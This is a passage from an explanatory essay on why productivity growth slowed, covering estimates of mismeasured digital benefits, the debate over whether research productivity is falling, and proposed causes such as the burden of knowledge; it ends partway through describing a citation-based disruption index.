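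Economists have tried to estimate the consumer surplus from internet access, which is what access is worth to people beyond what they pay for it. Since most free online services require internet access, the value of access should include the value of those services. Syverson updated several of these estimates to 2015, and most came to between $17 billion and $132 billion, or at most 5 percent of the gap.

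One method gives a much larger figure because it counts the value of the time people spend online as well as the money. Syverson valued all of the average person's 10.8 daily hours of leisure at the after-tax wage of $21.90, or about $86,300 a year, and added disposable income to get $128,400. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow had estimated that the internet could be worth up to 3 percent of this total, or about $3,850 per person. Broadband had spread from about 12 percent of the population to 80 percent since 2004, so the new benefit was up to $842 billion, or 31 percent of the missing output.

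That number probably overstates the value of people's free time, since few could sell every free hour at their usual wage. But it may understate the benefit of broadband, because it is calculated as if broadband were worth the same to each user in 2015 as in 2004, before YouTube and the iPhone. It includes the gains from more people getting online but leaves out the gains from the internet improving.

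The missing output also looks too large for the industries that would have had to produce it. Computer makers, computer services and the information sector together made up 7.7 percent of GDP in 2004. Their recorded output grew by 64 percent over the next 11 years, after inflation. To account for the gap, it would have had to grow by about 380 percent. (The paper prints 440 percent, which doesn't follow from its own figures.)

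Syverson's well-known international comparison is weaker evidence against mismeasurement than it sounds. Of 30 rich countries, all but Spain had a slowdown in productivity growth, and average growth fell from 2.58 to 1.38 percent a year. If free digital services were hiding growth, countries that used more of them should have had larger apparent slowdowns. Syverson found no relationship between the size of the slowdown and either the share of households with broadband or the share of output from digital industries. However, the broadband test covers only 25 countries, and its margin of error allows for a slowdown up to about 0.7 points larger in a country with 40 percentage points more broadband. The comparison doesn't support mismeasurement, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

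His last test compares two measures of the economy, one that adds up spending and one that adds up income. If companies paid workers to make products that they then gave away, income should exceed recorded spending. It did, by about 0.4 percent of GDP a year from 2005 to 2014. But the gap had opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and after 2004 the share of income going to profits rose while the share going to wages fell.

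Syverson later gave larger figures for the gap, including the $3 trillion mentioned earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Syverson on Productivity* (2018) quotes him putting the gap at $4 trillion and the largest estimate of digital benefits at about $900 billion, less than a quarter as much.

### Growth hidden by product turnover

The best evidence that official figures miss a lot of growth concerns how statisticians handle product replacement, and has little to do with the internet. When a product disappears and a different company's product takes its place, statisticians have no old price to compare with the new one. They usually assume that the price changed in line with those of surviving products, a method called imputation. If new products drive out old ones because they are better value, imputation overstates inflation and understates growth.

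Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2018), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, give an example. Suppose that 80 percent of products don't change and their prices rise by 4 percent. Another 10 percent are improved by their own makers, and rivals replace the last 10 percent with something better. In both of these groups prices fall by 6 percent after allowing for quality. True inflation is 2 percent. The statisticians leave out the replaced products and average the rest:

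$$\tfrac{8}{9}\times 4\% + \tfrac{1}{9}\times(-6\%) \approx 2.9\%$$

If total spending grows by 4 percent, true growth is 2 percent but the published figure is 1.1 percent.

To estimate the error in practice, the economists looked at what happened to surviving businesses. If newcomers offer better value, survivors should lose market share. The missing growth is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma-1}\,\ln\frac{S_{t-1}}{S_t}$$

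where $S$ is the market share of the establishments that operate in both years and $\sigma$ measures how readily customers switch between products. If $\sigma$ is 3 and the survivors' share shrinks by 1 percent, official figures have missed about half a point of growth. When customers switch easily, a small advantage is enough to take the same share, so the formula gives less missing growth.

*Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2019) used employment to measure market share and found that official US figures missed 0.54 percentage points of growth a year between 1983 and 2013. Over 30 years, that adds up to about 17 percent more output than the statistics show, enough to make incomes look considerably less stagnant than Cowen and Thiel thought. But the error rose only from 0.48 points a year in 1996–2005 to 0.65 in 2006–13, while measured productivity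 growth fell by 1.70 points, so the increase in the error explains a tenth of the slowdown. The paper likewise concluded that missing growth does not explain the sharp slowdown after 2005.

The one-tenth figure depends on how market share is measured. With payroll instead of employment, missing growth rises from 0.31 points before the slowdown to 0.73 points after it began, which would explain a quarter of the slowdown. The main estimate leaves out new establishments for their first five years, to give them time to grow. If they are counted immediately, missing growth falls from 0.27 to 0.14 points between the same periods, which would make the true slowdown slightly larger than the published one.

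Hotels, restaurants and shops account for more than 60 percent of the missing growth, probably because national chains were opening branches. The method counts a new branch that wins customers as an improvement in what people can buy. That seems fair if the food is better or the shop is closer, but a chain could also win customers by advertising. In the information sector, missing growth more than doubled after 2005, as the optimists would expect, but the sector employs so few people that this raised the national total by only 0.02 percentage points.

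### Asking people what free services are worth

Brynjolfsson tried to measure the value of free services more directly. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) argues that changes in consumer surplus are in principle a better measure of well-being than GDP. An earlier version by Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni describes experiments that offered people money to give up Facebook for a set period. The smallest payment someone will accept shows roughly what the service is worth to them. The experiments suggested that digital goods had brought large gains that GDP and productivity statistics miss.

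That conclusion is hard to dispute, but it concerns the total value of digital goods, while the slowdown depends on how fast that value grew. Web search and e-mail were already popular in 2004, so much of their value belongs to the period of fast growth. The value of the pastimes these services replaced must also be subtracted from the total, as with Kurzweil's estimate for social media. People may also demand a lot of money to leave Facebook while their friends stay on it, even if they would lose much less if everyone left together.

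By Syverson's figures, free services introduced since 2004 would have to be worth $8,400 a year to the average resident to fill the whole gap. Each $1,000 would fill about 12 percent of it.

Byrne and his co-authors doubt that the gains from free digital services belong in productivity. When a family buys a football and plays with it in the park, it combines a purchase with its own time, and GDP counts only the ball. They see an evening on YouTube the same way. Using an estimate by Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh, they calculate that counting the growing value of free digital services would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Including that value is reasonable when asking whether innovation slowed, because a free service can be as inventive as a paid one. But then earlier free services should count too, including broadcast television, which spread during the post-war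 boom.

Free AI services raise the same problem for current figures, but they can't explain the slowdown of 2005–2019, because hardly anyone used a chatbot before November 2022. In the US economy of about $30 trillion, they would add a percentage point of unmeasured growth each year only if their unpaid value to consumers rose by about $300 billion a year, or almost $900 per person. When a business uses a free chatbot to produce more, GDP already counts the extra output it sells.

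### The earlier slowdown

Most of this research covers the years after 2004, but the great stagnation thesis dates the slowdown from about 1970. The economist Zvi Griliches pointed out in 1994 that the slowdown after 1973 was concentrated in industries whose output is hard to measure, as one would expect if part of it were a measurement error. The slowdown after 2004 did not follow that pattern.

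Mismeasurement could explain the earlier slowdown entirely only if the error had grown by more than a percentage point a year around 1973. There is no good evidence of such a jump, but nobody has ruled it out as thoroughly as Byrne and Syverson did for the later period. The estimates of product turnover begin only in 1983, so they can't show whether the official figures missed less growth during the post-war boom.

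### The slowdown after correction

The table applies the corrections to the published slowdown in business-sector labour productivity after 2004. The last column uses the payroll version of missing growth and Syverson's 31 percent for free services.

| Change in the slowdown, percentage points a year | Central estimates | Estimates that favour the optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Published slowdown | 1.82 | 1.82 |
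| Equipment, software and intangibles | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| Internet access, online shopping, globalisation and fracking | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Product turnover | −0.17 | −0.42 |
| Free digital services | −0.30 | −0.57 |
| **Slowdown that remains** | **1.48** | **0.96** |

The sums are approximate, because the studies cover slightly different years and some corrections may include the same gain. About four fifths of the slowdown remains under the central estimates, and a little over half under the more generous ones. An optimist could reject the first correction as too speculative, which would reduce the lower figure to 0.65 points. Excluding free services because they aren't market output would make the central estimate 1.78 points, almost the same as the published slowdown.

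## Are ideas getting harder to find?

If Cowen is right that growth slowed because the low-hanging fruit had gone, each further advance should take more research than the last. Economists can check this by comparing progress with the amount of research behind it. In the best-known attempt, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The detailed figures below come from the working paper of the same title (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017).

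### Growth per researcher

The four economists, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, start from an identity:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \text{research productivity} \times S$$

Here $A$ is the level of a technology, $\dot A/A$ is its growth rate, and $S$ is the effective number of researchers. Research productivity is defined as growth divided by researchers, so the equation is always true. If 100 researchers keep a technology improving by 2 percent a year, each contributes 0.02 percentage points. If it later takes 200 researchers to maintain that growth rate, research productivity has halved, even though the technology is improving as fast as before.

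The equation becomes a testable claim if we assume that research productivity is constant. Many models of economic growth assume this, including Paul Romer's 1990 model. In these models, a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a steady percentage rate forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Jones pointed out in 1995 that the United States had greatly expanded its research without growing faster. Other economists answered that the number of products had grown too, so the amount of research devoted to each product, and the productivity of that research, might not have changed. Bloom and his co-authors studied individual technologies mainly to test that answer.

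"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of American men with at least four years of college. If a company spends $1 billion on R&D and these men earn $100,000 on average, the company has 10,000 effective researchers. Some of the money goes to equipment and materials, so this is the number of people the company could have hired if it had spent everything on salaries.

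"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" has good reason to divide research spending by wages instead of consumer prices. Salaries rise faster than prices as the economy grows, so a laboratory with a fixed staff would wrongly appear to be expanding if its spending were adjusted only for inflation. Dividing by wages is also meant to adjust for ability, because less able researchers should be paid less and so count for less.

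### Chips, from the raw numbers

The doubling of transistors per chip every two years, described earlier, is called Moore's law. Its growth rate is $\ln 2/2$, or about 35 percent a year, with continuous compounding, which is equivalent to 41 percent compounded annually. Bloom and colleagues assume that the rate stayed at 35 percent from 1971 to 2014.

For the research behind it, they added up the R&D of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world, then divided by the wage. If research effort in 1971 is 1, effort in 2014 was 18. Research productivity in the two years was therefore

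$$\frac{35}{1} = 35 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{35}{18} \approx 1.9$$

Research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. That is about 6.8 percent a year, or a halving roughly every ten years. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took two years in both 1971 and 2014, but at the 1971 level of research effort, the 2014 doubling would have taken 36 years.

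The factor of 18 depends on which research counts. Firms such as IBM and Samsung do much research unrelated to processors, and even at Intel the share of patents for semiconductors fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. When the economists weighted each firm's spending by that share, the factor dropped to 8. A broader count, which gives less weight to conglomerates and makers of memory chips, gives a factor of 26.

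The factor of 347 for Intel alone is misleading because it mostly reflects the company's growth since 1971, when it was young and did 0.4 percent of the industry's R&D. The lowest estimate, a factor of 8, still means a fall of 4.8 percent a year, or a halving every 14.5 years.

Discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, also help chip designers and make chip research look more productive than it is. This could have created the measured decline in productivity only if such help was greater in the 1970s than later. Missing data are a bigger worry, because if the records leave out many early firms, research effort rose by less than it appears. To limit this problem, the economists included old firms that few people remember, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

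### Crops, medicine and companies

The table gives the main results. The crop rows count research on seeds only, and the disease rows measure research by published clinical trials. The halving times are calculated from the annual rates.

| Case | Measure of progress | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity, percent a year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | TFP growth | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 5.1 | 14 |
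| Computer chips | Growth in transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 6.8 | 10 |
| Corn | Growth in yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 9.9 | 7 |
| Soybeans | Growth in yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 7.3 | 9 |
| Wheat | Growth in yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 6.1 | 11 |
| Cotton | Growth in yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 3.4 | 20 |
| New drugs | Number approved by the FDA | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 3.5 | 20 |
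| Cancer | Years of life saved | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5.1 | 14 |
| Breast cancer | Years of life saved | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 10.1 | 7 |
| Heart disease | Years of life saved | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 7.2 | 10 |
| Listed companies | Growth in sales | Three decades, after 1980 | 4-fold | 11.1 | 6 |

(The widely quoted halving time of 13 years for the whole economy comes from a summary table in the working paper that uses 5.3 percent instead of 5.1.)

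The crop results depend on what counts as research. If only seed research (breeding and genetic modification) counts, research productivity falls by an average of nearly 7 percent a year across the four crops. If research on pesticides and other crop protection counts too, the average decline is about 3 percent a year, and research productivity for cotton rises by 1.3 percent a year. Pesticides clearly affect how much farmers harvest, so the broader count seems at least as fair. The published abstract's claim that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look" is therefore slightly too strong, though three of the four crops still show a substantial decline.

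Medicine needed a different measure of progress. American life expectancy has risen by a fairly constant 1.8 years per decade since 1950, so the economists count years gained instead of percentage growth. For a single disease, they multiply three numbers:

$$\text{years saved} = \text{share of deaths} \times \text{years lost per death} \times \text{percentage fall in the death rate}$$

Suppose a disease causes 20 percent of deaths, each person who dies of it loses 20 years of life, and the death rate from the disease falls by 1 percent. The gain is 0.2 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.04 years of life per person, or 40 years per 1,000 people. For all cancers, the actual gain peaked at over 100 years per 1,000 people around 1990 and fell to about 60 in the 2000s.

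Data on spending for each disease are hard to find, so the economists measured research effort by the number of scientific papers about the disease, or the number that reported clinical trials. The choice matters a great deal for cancer as a whole. Papers reporting trials rose 14-fold between 1975 and 2006, but all papers rose only 3.5-fold. Research productivity per paper fell by just 0.6 percent a year over the period, and it rose until the mid-1980s. The evidence of a decline for cancer as a whole is therefore weak, but research productivity for breast cancer and heart disease clearly fell by both measures.

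The evidence from new drugs is mixed too. Research productivity fell to an eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to a fifth by 2014 as approvals picked up. A simple count of approvals also gives a cure the same weight as a minor improvement.

The company data cover publicly traded American firms that report R&D. Research productivity fell by 4.2 to 14.5 percent a year, depending on whether progress is measured by sales, market value, employment or sales per worker, and on how long the firms were observed. Among the 469 firms with sales data for three decades, only about 12 percent became more productive at research.

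These figures are the least convincing. A successful young company grows quickly in percentage terms, then slows as it fills its market, while its research budget keeps growing, so its research productivity would fall even if its engineers' ideas were as good as ever. The economists also left out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, but this makes little difference. When they counted any growth below 1 percent as 1 percent, the decline in research productivity only eased from 11.1 to 10.3 percent a year.

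Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund repeated the company analysis for China and Germany in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (2020). They found falling research productivity in both countries, so the pattern isn't limited to American firms or accounting. But as in the United States, a company's growth is an imperfect measure of its ideas. Many Chinese firms could also grow quickly at first by adopting foreign technology, which gets harder as they catch up.

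### The whole economy

Research on one technology can become less productive without any slowdown in the economy as a whole. Engineers got less and less out of improving the steam engine, but by then they could work on electricity instead. The case studies would miss such a shift, so Bloom and colleagues also compare TFP growth with the country's total research effort. They measure that effort by investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, music, books and films.

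Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The fall in productivity is the product of the 23-fold rise in effort and a 1.8-fold slowdown in TFP growth. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.7, entirely because research effort increased. The computer boom of the 1990s interrupted the trend only slightly.

The finding is largely independent of the great stagnation thesis, because research productivity can fall for decades while growth stays steady, provided the country keeps adding researchers fast enough. At the measured rate of decline, it has to double its research effort about every 14 years. If effort grows more slowly, economic growth should slow, and Bloom and his co-authors suggest that this may have contributed to the slowdown since the early 2000s.

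"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole. This doesn't mean that chips are an especially exhausted field, because they also improved much faster. Each 1 percent improvement in chips went with a fall in research productivity of only about 0.2 percent, compared with more than 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in total factor productivity (TFP) in the whole economy.

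Some of the decline might come from researchers duplicating one another's work. As a check, the economists assumed that doubling the number of researchers produces only about 68 percent more ideas, even when ideas are no harder to find. Under that assumption, economy-wide research productivity still falls by 4.1 percent a year, halving every 17 years.

### Percentages or amounts

In September 2021, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues published a long critique online, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They object first to the word "ideas". Bloom and his co-authors define an idea as whatever improves a technology by a fixed percentage, even if no scientist would call it an idea. They admit this in the paper and say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. But in an article for managers, they wrote about "unique,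 original, and untapped ideas" without explaining the technical meaning.

Whether research productivity rises or falls can depend on whether growth is measured in percentages or amounts. In an example from the critique, wheat yields start at 100 bushels an acre in 1970 and grow by 3 percent a year, but the growth rate gradually falls to 2 percent by 2010. The number of researchers stays the same. Their productivity falls by a third when measured by percentage growth but rises by 80 percent when measured in bushels, because yields are so much higher by 2010 that 2 percent is 5.4 bushels, compared with 3 bushels at the start.

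The yearly increase in the number of transistors on a chip was over a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times the research. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, which reverses the conclusion that ideas for improving chips are getting harder to find.

Guzey and colleagues also accuse the study of switching between the two measures. It counts life expectancy in years because life expectancy rises linearly, but counts crop yields in percentages even though they also rise linearly. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, also raises the question of why percentages should be the standard.

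Bloom and his co-authors replied that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentages because living standards in countries such as the United States have grown exponentially for more than a century. They added that if something grows only linearly while research grows exponentially, exponential growth is certainly getting harder to achieve.

Their reply is right, but it defends the longer title, not the one they used. A stronger point in their favor is that chips are the only case in which the choice of measure reverses the result. Seed research effort rose between 6-fold and 23-fold, so if crop yields rose by the same number of bushels each year, the bushels gained per unit of research fell by the same factor. The disease figures are already in years. For chips, a fixed number of transistors is a strange unit of progress, because an extra 100,000 transformed a processor in 1982 but would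 be unnoticeable in one with billions.

The economist Thomas Philippon applied the argument about amounts to the whole economy in *Additive Growth* (2022). He presented evidence that TFP grows by constant amounts instead of constant percentages, as in the "slowing rate" column of the first section's table of growth patterns. Guzey and colleagues had also noticed that US TFP had followed a straight line since 1950. A straight line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart over such a period, because if both start at the same value and end at double that value, they never differ by more than about 6 percent in between.

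If Philippon is right that TFP grows linearly, much of the great stagnation needs no special explanation. By Gordon's figures, TFP grew by 1.89 percent a year in 1920–70. If it had kept rising by the same absolute amount each year, its growth rate would have averaged about 1.0 percent in 1970–2014, compared with the actual 0.64 percent. Linear growth would therefore account for almost three quarters of the fall in the growth rate, but not for the revival of 1994–2004 or the slump that followed.

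But constant yearly gains in TFP don't imply constant research productivity. If the economy gained the same amount of TFP each year while the amount of research grew 23-fold, each unit of research came to achieve a twenty-third as much. Philippon's evidence changes what we should regard as normal growth, but it doesn't make research look any more productive.

### Whether TFP measures innovation

Bloom said in an interview with Cowen that individual fields obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for them. Guzey and colleagues take this as an admission that the case studies can't show whether ideas are getting harder to find. In their view, the answer then depends on the figures for the whole economy, which use total factor productivity (TFP), a measure of innovation they call terrible.

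Their best example is the decade from 1973 to 1982, when US TFP fell by about 2 percent. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields by 16 percent and life expectancy by 2.6 years, and nobody believes that American technology went backwards. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per head had doubled. As earlier sections explained, TFP also reflects recessions, the movement of resources between firms, and errors in measuring capital.

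These examples show that TFP can fail to reflect a decade of innovation, but the measurement error would have to be far larger to overturn the result. If research productivity had stayed constant since the 1930s, a 23-fold increase in research should have produced a 23-fold increase in growth. Even an economy that started at 1 percent a year would now be growing by 23 percent.

Guzey and colleagues think official statistics leave out most of the value of the internet. They ask their readers, whom they assume to earn $200,000, whether they would rather give up the internet or half their salary. If everyone would give up half their income, and the internet had therefore doubled American living standards over 30 years without being recorded, that would add about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth. Recorded TFP growth since 2000 has been about 1 percent a year, so the true figure would be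 about 3.3 percent, and the 41-fold fall in research productivity would shrink to about 12-fold. That is still a steep decline, even on an assumption far more generous than any estimate in the literature on mismeasurement.

The critique's question about new fields is harder to answer. The case studies follow technologies that already existed around 1970, so they leave out whatever researchers achieved by starting new ones. Only the economy-wide data include those achievements, and only to the extent that they raised TFP.

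### Whether researchers have become less able

Guzey and colleagues also try to show that the result for chips is fragile. They start with the 18-fold rise in research effort and reduce it in four steps:

- Counting only semiconductor research cuts it to 8-fold, as the study itself reports.
- Firms now also design solar cells, sensors and other devices, so perhaps only half of that research concerns processors. That leaves 4-fold.
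- The most talented engineers may have left for software. If the typical chip researcher slipped from the top 0.25 percent of ability to the top 0.75 percent, each might produce a quarter as many ideas, which would cancel the rest of the increase.
- If old, bureaucratic companies also make their researchers half as effective, finding ideas has become twice as easy since 1971.

The critics say they don't believe this conclusion and only want to show how much the estimate depends on what it leaves out. Bloom and his co-authors asked in response whether anyone really thinks the number of equally able people working on Moore's law worldwide was the same in 1975 and 2005.

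The first two steps are reasonable, although the second is a guess. With those two steps, research effort rises 4-fold, so research productivity would have halved about every 21 years instead of every ten. The last step is different because bureaucracy itself lowers research productivity. If bureaucracy is to blame, chip companies do get less from each researcher, but not because ideas are harder to find.

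Ability is the most serious of the four. The study assumes that wages reflect ability, so a firm that hires weaker researchers pays less and is counted as having fewer effective researchers. But pay varies much less than talent does. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who was about to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard. The average man with a degree earned $20,516, so the study's method would count Wozniak as 1.2 researchers.

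In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, the economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu examined how expanding the research workforce affects researchers' average ability. People who are unusually good at research tend to go into it first. When a country expands its research workforce, it has to recruit people with less aptitude, so average ability falls. This fall accounts for some of the apparent decline in research productivity, and it means that effective research effort has grown by less than spending suggests.

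Lower average ability among researchers can explain part of the decline in research productivity, but hardly all of it. For lower ability to account for the whole 41-fold fall, the average researcher of the 2000s would have to be about one fortieth as productive as one from the 1930s on equally hard problems. Better training or selection could speed up research if talent is short, but would do less if the remaining discoveries are harder.

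### Harder to find, or harder to turn into growth

So the amount of research behind each percentage point of growth has risen a great deal, and none of these criticisms comes close to removing the increase. The claim that ideas are the scarce part is an interpretation. Companies do research to get inventions, and inventions then have to raise output. Something could have gone wrong at either stage:

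$$\frac{\text{growth}}{\text{research}} = \frac{\text{inventions}}{\text{research}} \times \frac{\text{growth}}{\text{inventions}}$$

If inventions per researcher rise by half but the growth from each invention falls by two thirds, research productivity halves, even though inventing has become easier.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) separated the two stages using 45 years of data on the patents of all US firms. It found that the average number of patents per unit of R&D has risen, and that a given percentage increase in a firm's R&D goes with at least as large an increase in its patents as it used to. After accounting for how much research firms do, it found no systematic long-run fall in patenting.

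At the second stage, they found that firms whose patents grow faster also have faster growth in labour productivity, and that this relationship has stayed fairly steady. But average growth has declined among firms with the same growth in patents. Fort and her co-authors conclude that innovation contributes as much to growth as it did four decades ago, but that other sources of firms' growth have weakened. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, new ideas may just be "harder to sell".

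Their conclusion depends on whether a patent represents as much invention as it used to. Firms can split one invention into several patents, or file patents mainly to obstruct competitors, and patent offices can become more lenient. Bloom and his co-authors cite a 1994 review by Griliches, which summarised evidence that patents per research dollar had been falling. A later rise could mean that research improved or that patents got easier to obtain.

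The steady link between patents and productivity is some evidence against dilution, though not conclusive, because worthless patents shouldn't go with faster growth. If every firm filed more patents for the same amount of invention, and did so at a rising rate, firms with faster patent growth would still outperform the others because they would still be inventing more. But average growth for a given rise in patents would fall, which is what Fort and colleagues observed and attributed to other causes.

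Bloom and his co-authors had also suggested possible causes other than a shortage of ideas. Established firms may do more "defensive" research to protect their markets, and a decline in basic research may have hurt other research. Defensive research could fit both sets of results, because it produces many patents but little growth.

The answer affects what more research could achieve. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and his co-authors are right, and the only constraint is that each researcher achieves less, then adding enough researchers, human or artificial, could bring back rapid growth. If Fort and her co-authors are right, the added researchers would produce plenty of inventions, but growth would still depend on how well firms used them.

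## Why discovery might slow

Each percentage point of growth takes far more research than it used to, and economists disagree about why. *Against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares research to a car that uses extra fuel without going faster, which could be because it is climbing a hill or because its engine is wasting fuel. Discoveries may be getting harder, like the climb, because researchers have already made the easiest ones. Or research may have become less efficient, like the engine, because researchers need ever more years of study or because funders and journals steer them towards safe projects. Machines that did research would face any shortage of easy discoveries too, but they might work more efficiently.

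### Exhaustion

Exhaustion, which economists also call "fishing out", means that people make the easiest discoveries first. If the first discovery in a field takes one year of work, the second two, and so on, the first ten take 55 years of work and the next ten take 155, even when the researchers are as able and well organised as ever.

Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, discuss the idea that easy discoveries run out in waves, as in Gordon's account of the industrial revolutions. On this view, a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most industries and prompts further inventions in them, brings a burst of growth that fades as its uses run out. Another such technology would bring new easy discoveries. But they also cite work showing that watchmaking and ship safety improved a good deal during the Industrial Revolution without depending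 on fossil fuels, so a general habit of tinkering may have mattered more than any one technology.

Nobody can list the discoveries that remain, so economists mostly infer exhaustion from falling research productivity, which could have other causes.

### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones (2008) proposes another cause in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*. (He is not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom.) Everyone is born knowing nothing, so as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or they can specialise, which makes them depend on colleagues. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

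Jones tested the idea on US patents from 1975 to 1999 and found three trends:

- Age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade, among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35.
- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 categories of technology.
- Inventors who worked alone became less likely to change fields between one patent and the next. Jones interprets this as a 6 percent increase in specialisation per decade.

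The age data are the weakest of these. Jones took birth dates from a public website, which gave a unique match for only about 56,000 of 224,000 inventors, and the matched inventors were not a random sample.

He also compared fields, estimating how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams and more specialised inventors. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41. But inventors' average age at their first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories. Jones's explanation is that people choose their fields, and would avoid drug research if it required many more years of study for the same lifetime income. In his model, people in such fields therefore learn a narrower part of the subject instead of studying for longer.

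Longer training can explain very little of the fall in research productivity. At Jones's rate, inventors start about 2.6 years later after four decades, which shortens a career that would have run from 29 to 65 by 7 percent. Larger teams could matter more. If each inventor is named on as many patents as before, the growth in team size between 1975 and 1999 lowers the ratio of patents to inventors by about a quarter. Research productivity falls by about 70 percent over 24 years at the economy-wide rate that Bloom and his co-authors estimated, so larger teams would explain only part of the fall.

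Some of Jones's trends may also have other causes. Scientists may train longer because permanent jobs are scarce, and teams may grow because equipment is expensive or e-mail makes collaboration easier. The comparison between fields is better evidence for the burden of knowledge, though expensive equipment could also explain large teams in drug research.

Growth figures can't separate the burden of knowledge from exhaustion. In simplified form, long-run productivity growth in Jones's model is

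$$g = \frac{(1-\sigma)\,n}{1-\chi+B}$$

where $n$ is population growth and $\sigma$ measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work. The term $\chi$ measures how existing technology affects a researcher's output, and is negative if the easy discoveries have gone. $B$ stands for the part of his formula that reflects narrowing expertise. With population growth of 1 percent and the other terms at zero, productivity grows by 1 percent a year. Setting $\chi$ to −1 halves that rate, and so does setting $B$ to 1. But better ways of learning would reduce only $B$.

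Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, adds that collaboration takes time and effort, so a team of specialists achieves less than its combined knowledge would suggest. He also points out that researchers in rich countries are getting older and that the world is producing fewer potential innovators. If he is right, countries will find it harder to offset falling research productivity by adding researchers.

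### Cautious institutions

The institutional explanation is that grant committees, peer reviewers and employers reward safe work. A scientist who must win a new grant every few years has good reason to choose a project that will certainly produce papers over one that will probably fail. In a related complaint, Thiel said that government money had made science bureaucratic and uniform.

The best-known evidence that research yields less for the money spent on it comes from a survey by the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen, published in The Atlantic in 2018. They asked scientists to pick the more important of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* gives the example of a physicist choosing between giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007, and the Compton effect, which won in 1927. Collison and Nielsen then calculated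 how often discoveries from each decade beat those from other decades. In their summary, quoted by the blog Nanopolitan (2018), they wrote that progress is "barely keeping pace with the past" despite vast increases in time and money.

Physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s to 1930s, the years of the quantum revolution, highest and saw a broad decline after that. Chemistry and medicine did better in the second half of the century than in the first, with no clear trend within the second half, according to *Science is getting harder*. Although the best discoveries became less impressive only in physics, far more people were doing research by the end of the century, so even steady quality implies less progress per scientist.

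The survey can't detect an increase in the number of great discoveries, because the number of Nobel prizes hardly changes. This also makes another of Collison and Nielsen's findings ambiguous. Only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize by 2018, according to Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). They thought this suggested that recent work was weaker, but discoveries would also wait longer for a prize if more of them deserved one. Neither result identifies a cause, since physics could have declined through exhaustion, a growing burden of knowledge or timid funders.

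Cowen and Southwood looked at many more measures. Ricochet's *If the Rate of Scientific Progress Is Slowing* quotes their conclusion that there is good and wide-ranging evidence of a slowdown. They found that measures of progress per person mostly show a slowdown, while measures of total progress mostly look healthy. For example, world output has recently grown by 3 to 4 percent a year, which they think is faster than in earlier centuries. Much of that growth comes from poor countries catching up, so it is weak evidence about science. The distinction is still useful, because a patient waiting for a cure cares about total progress, while a government deciding whether to hire more scientists needs to know how much each one adds.

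### Measuring disruption

Park, Leahey and Funk, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, published in Nature in 2023, tried to measure changes across all of science. They distinguish work that makes earlier research obsolete from work that builds on it. If a paper is disruptive, later authors should cite it without also citing the studies in its reference list. The CD index measures this:

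$$CD = \frac{F - B}{F + B + R}$$

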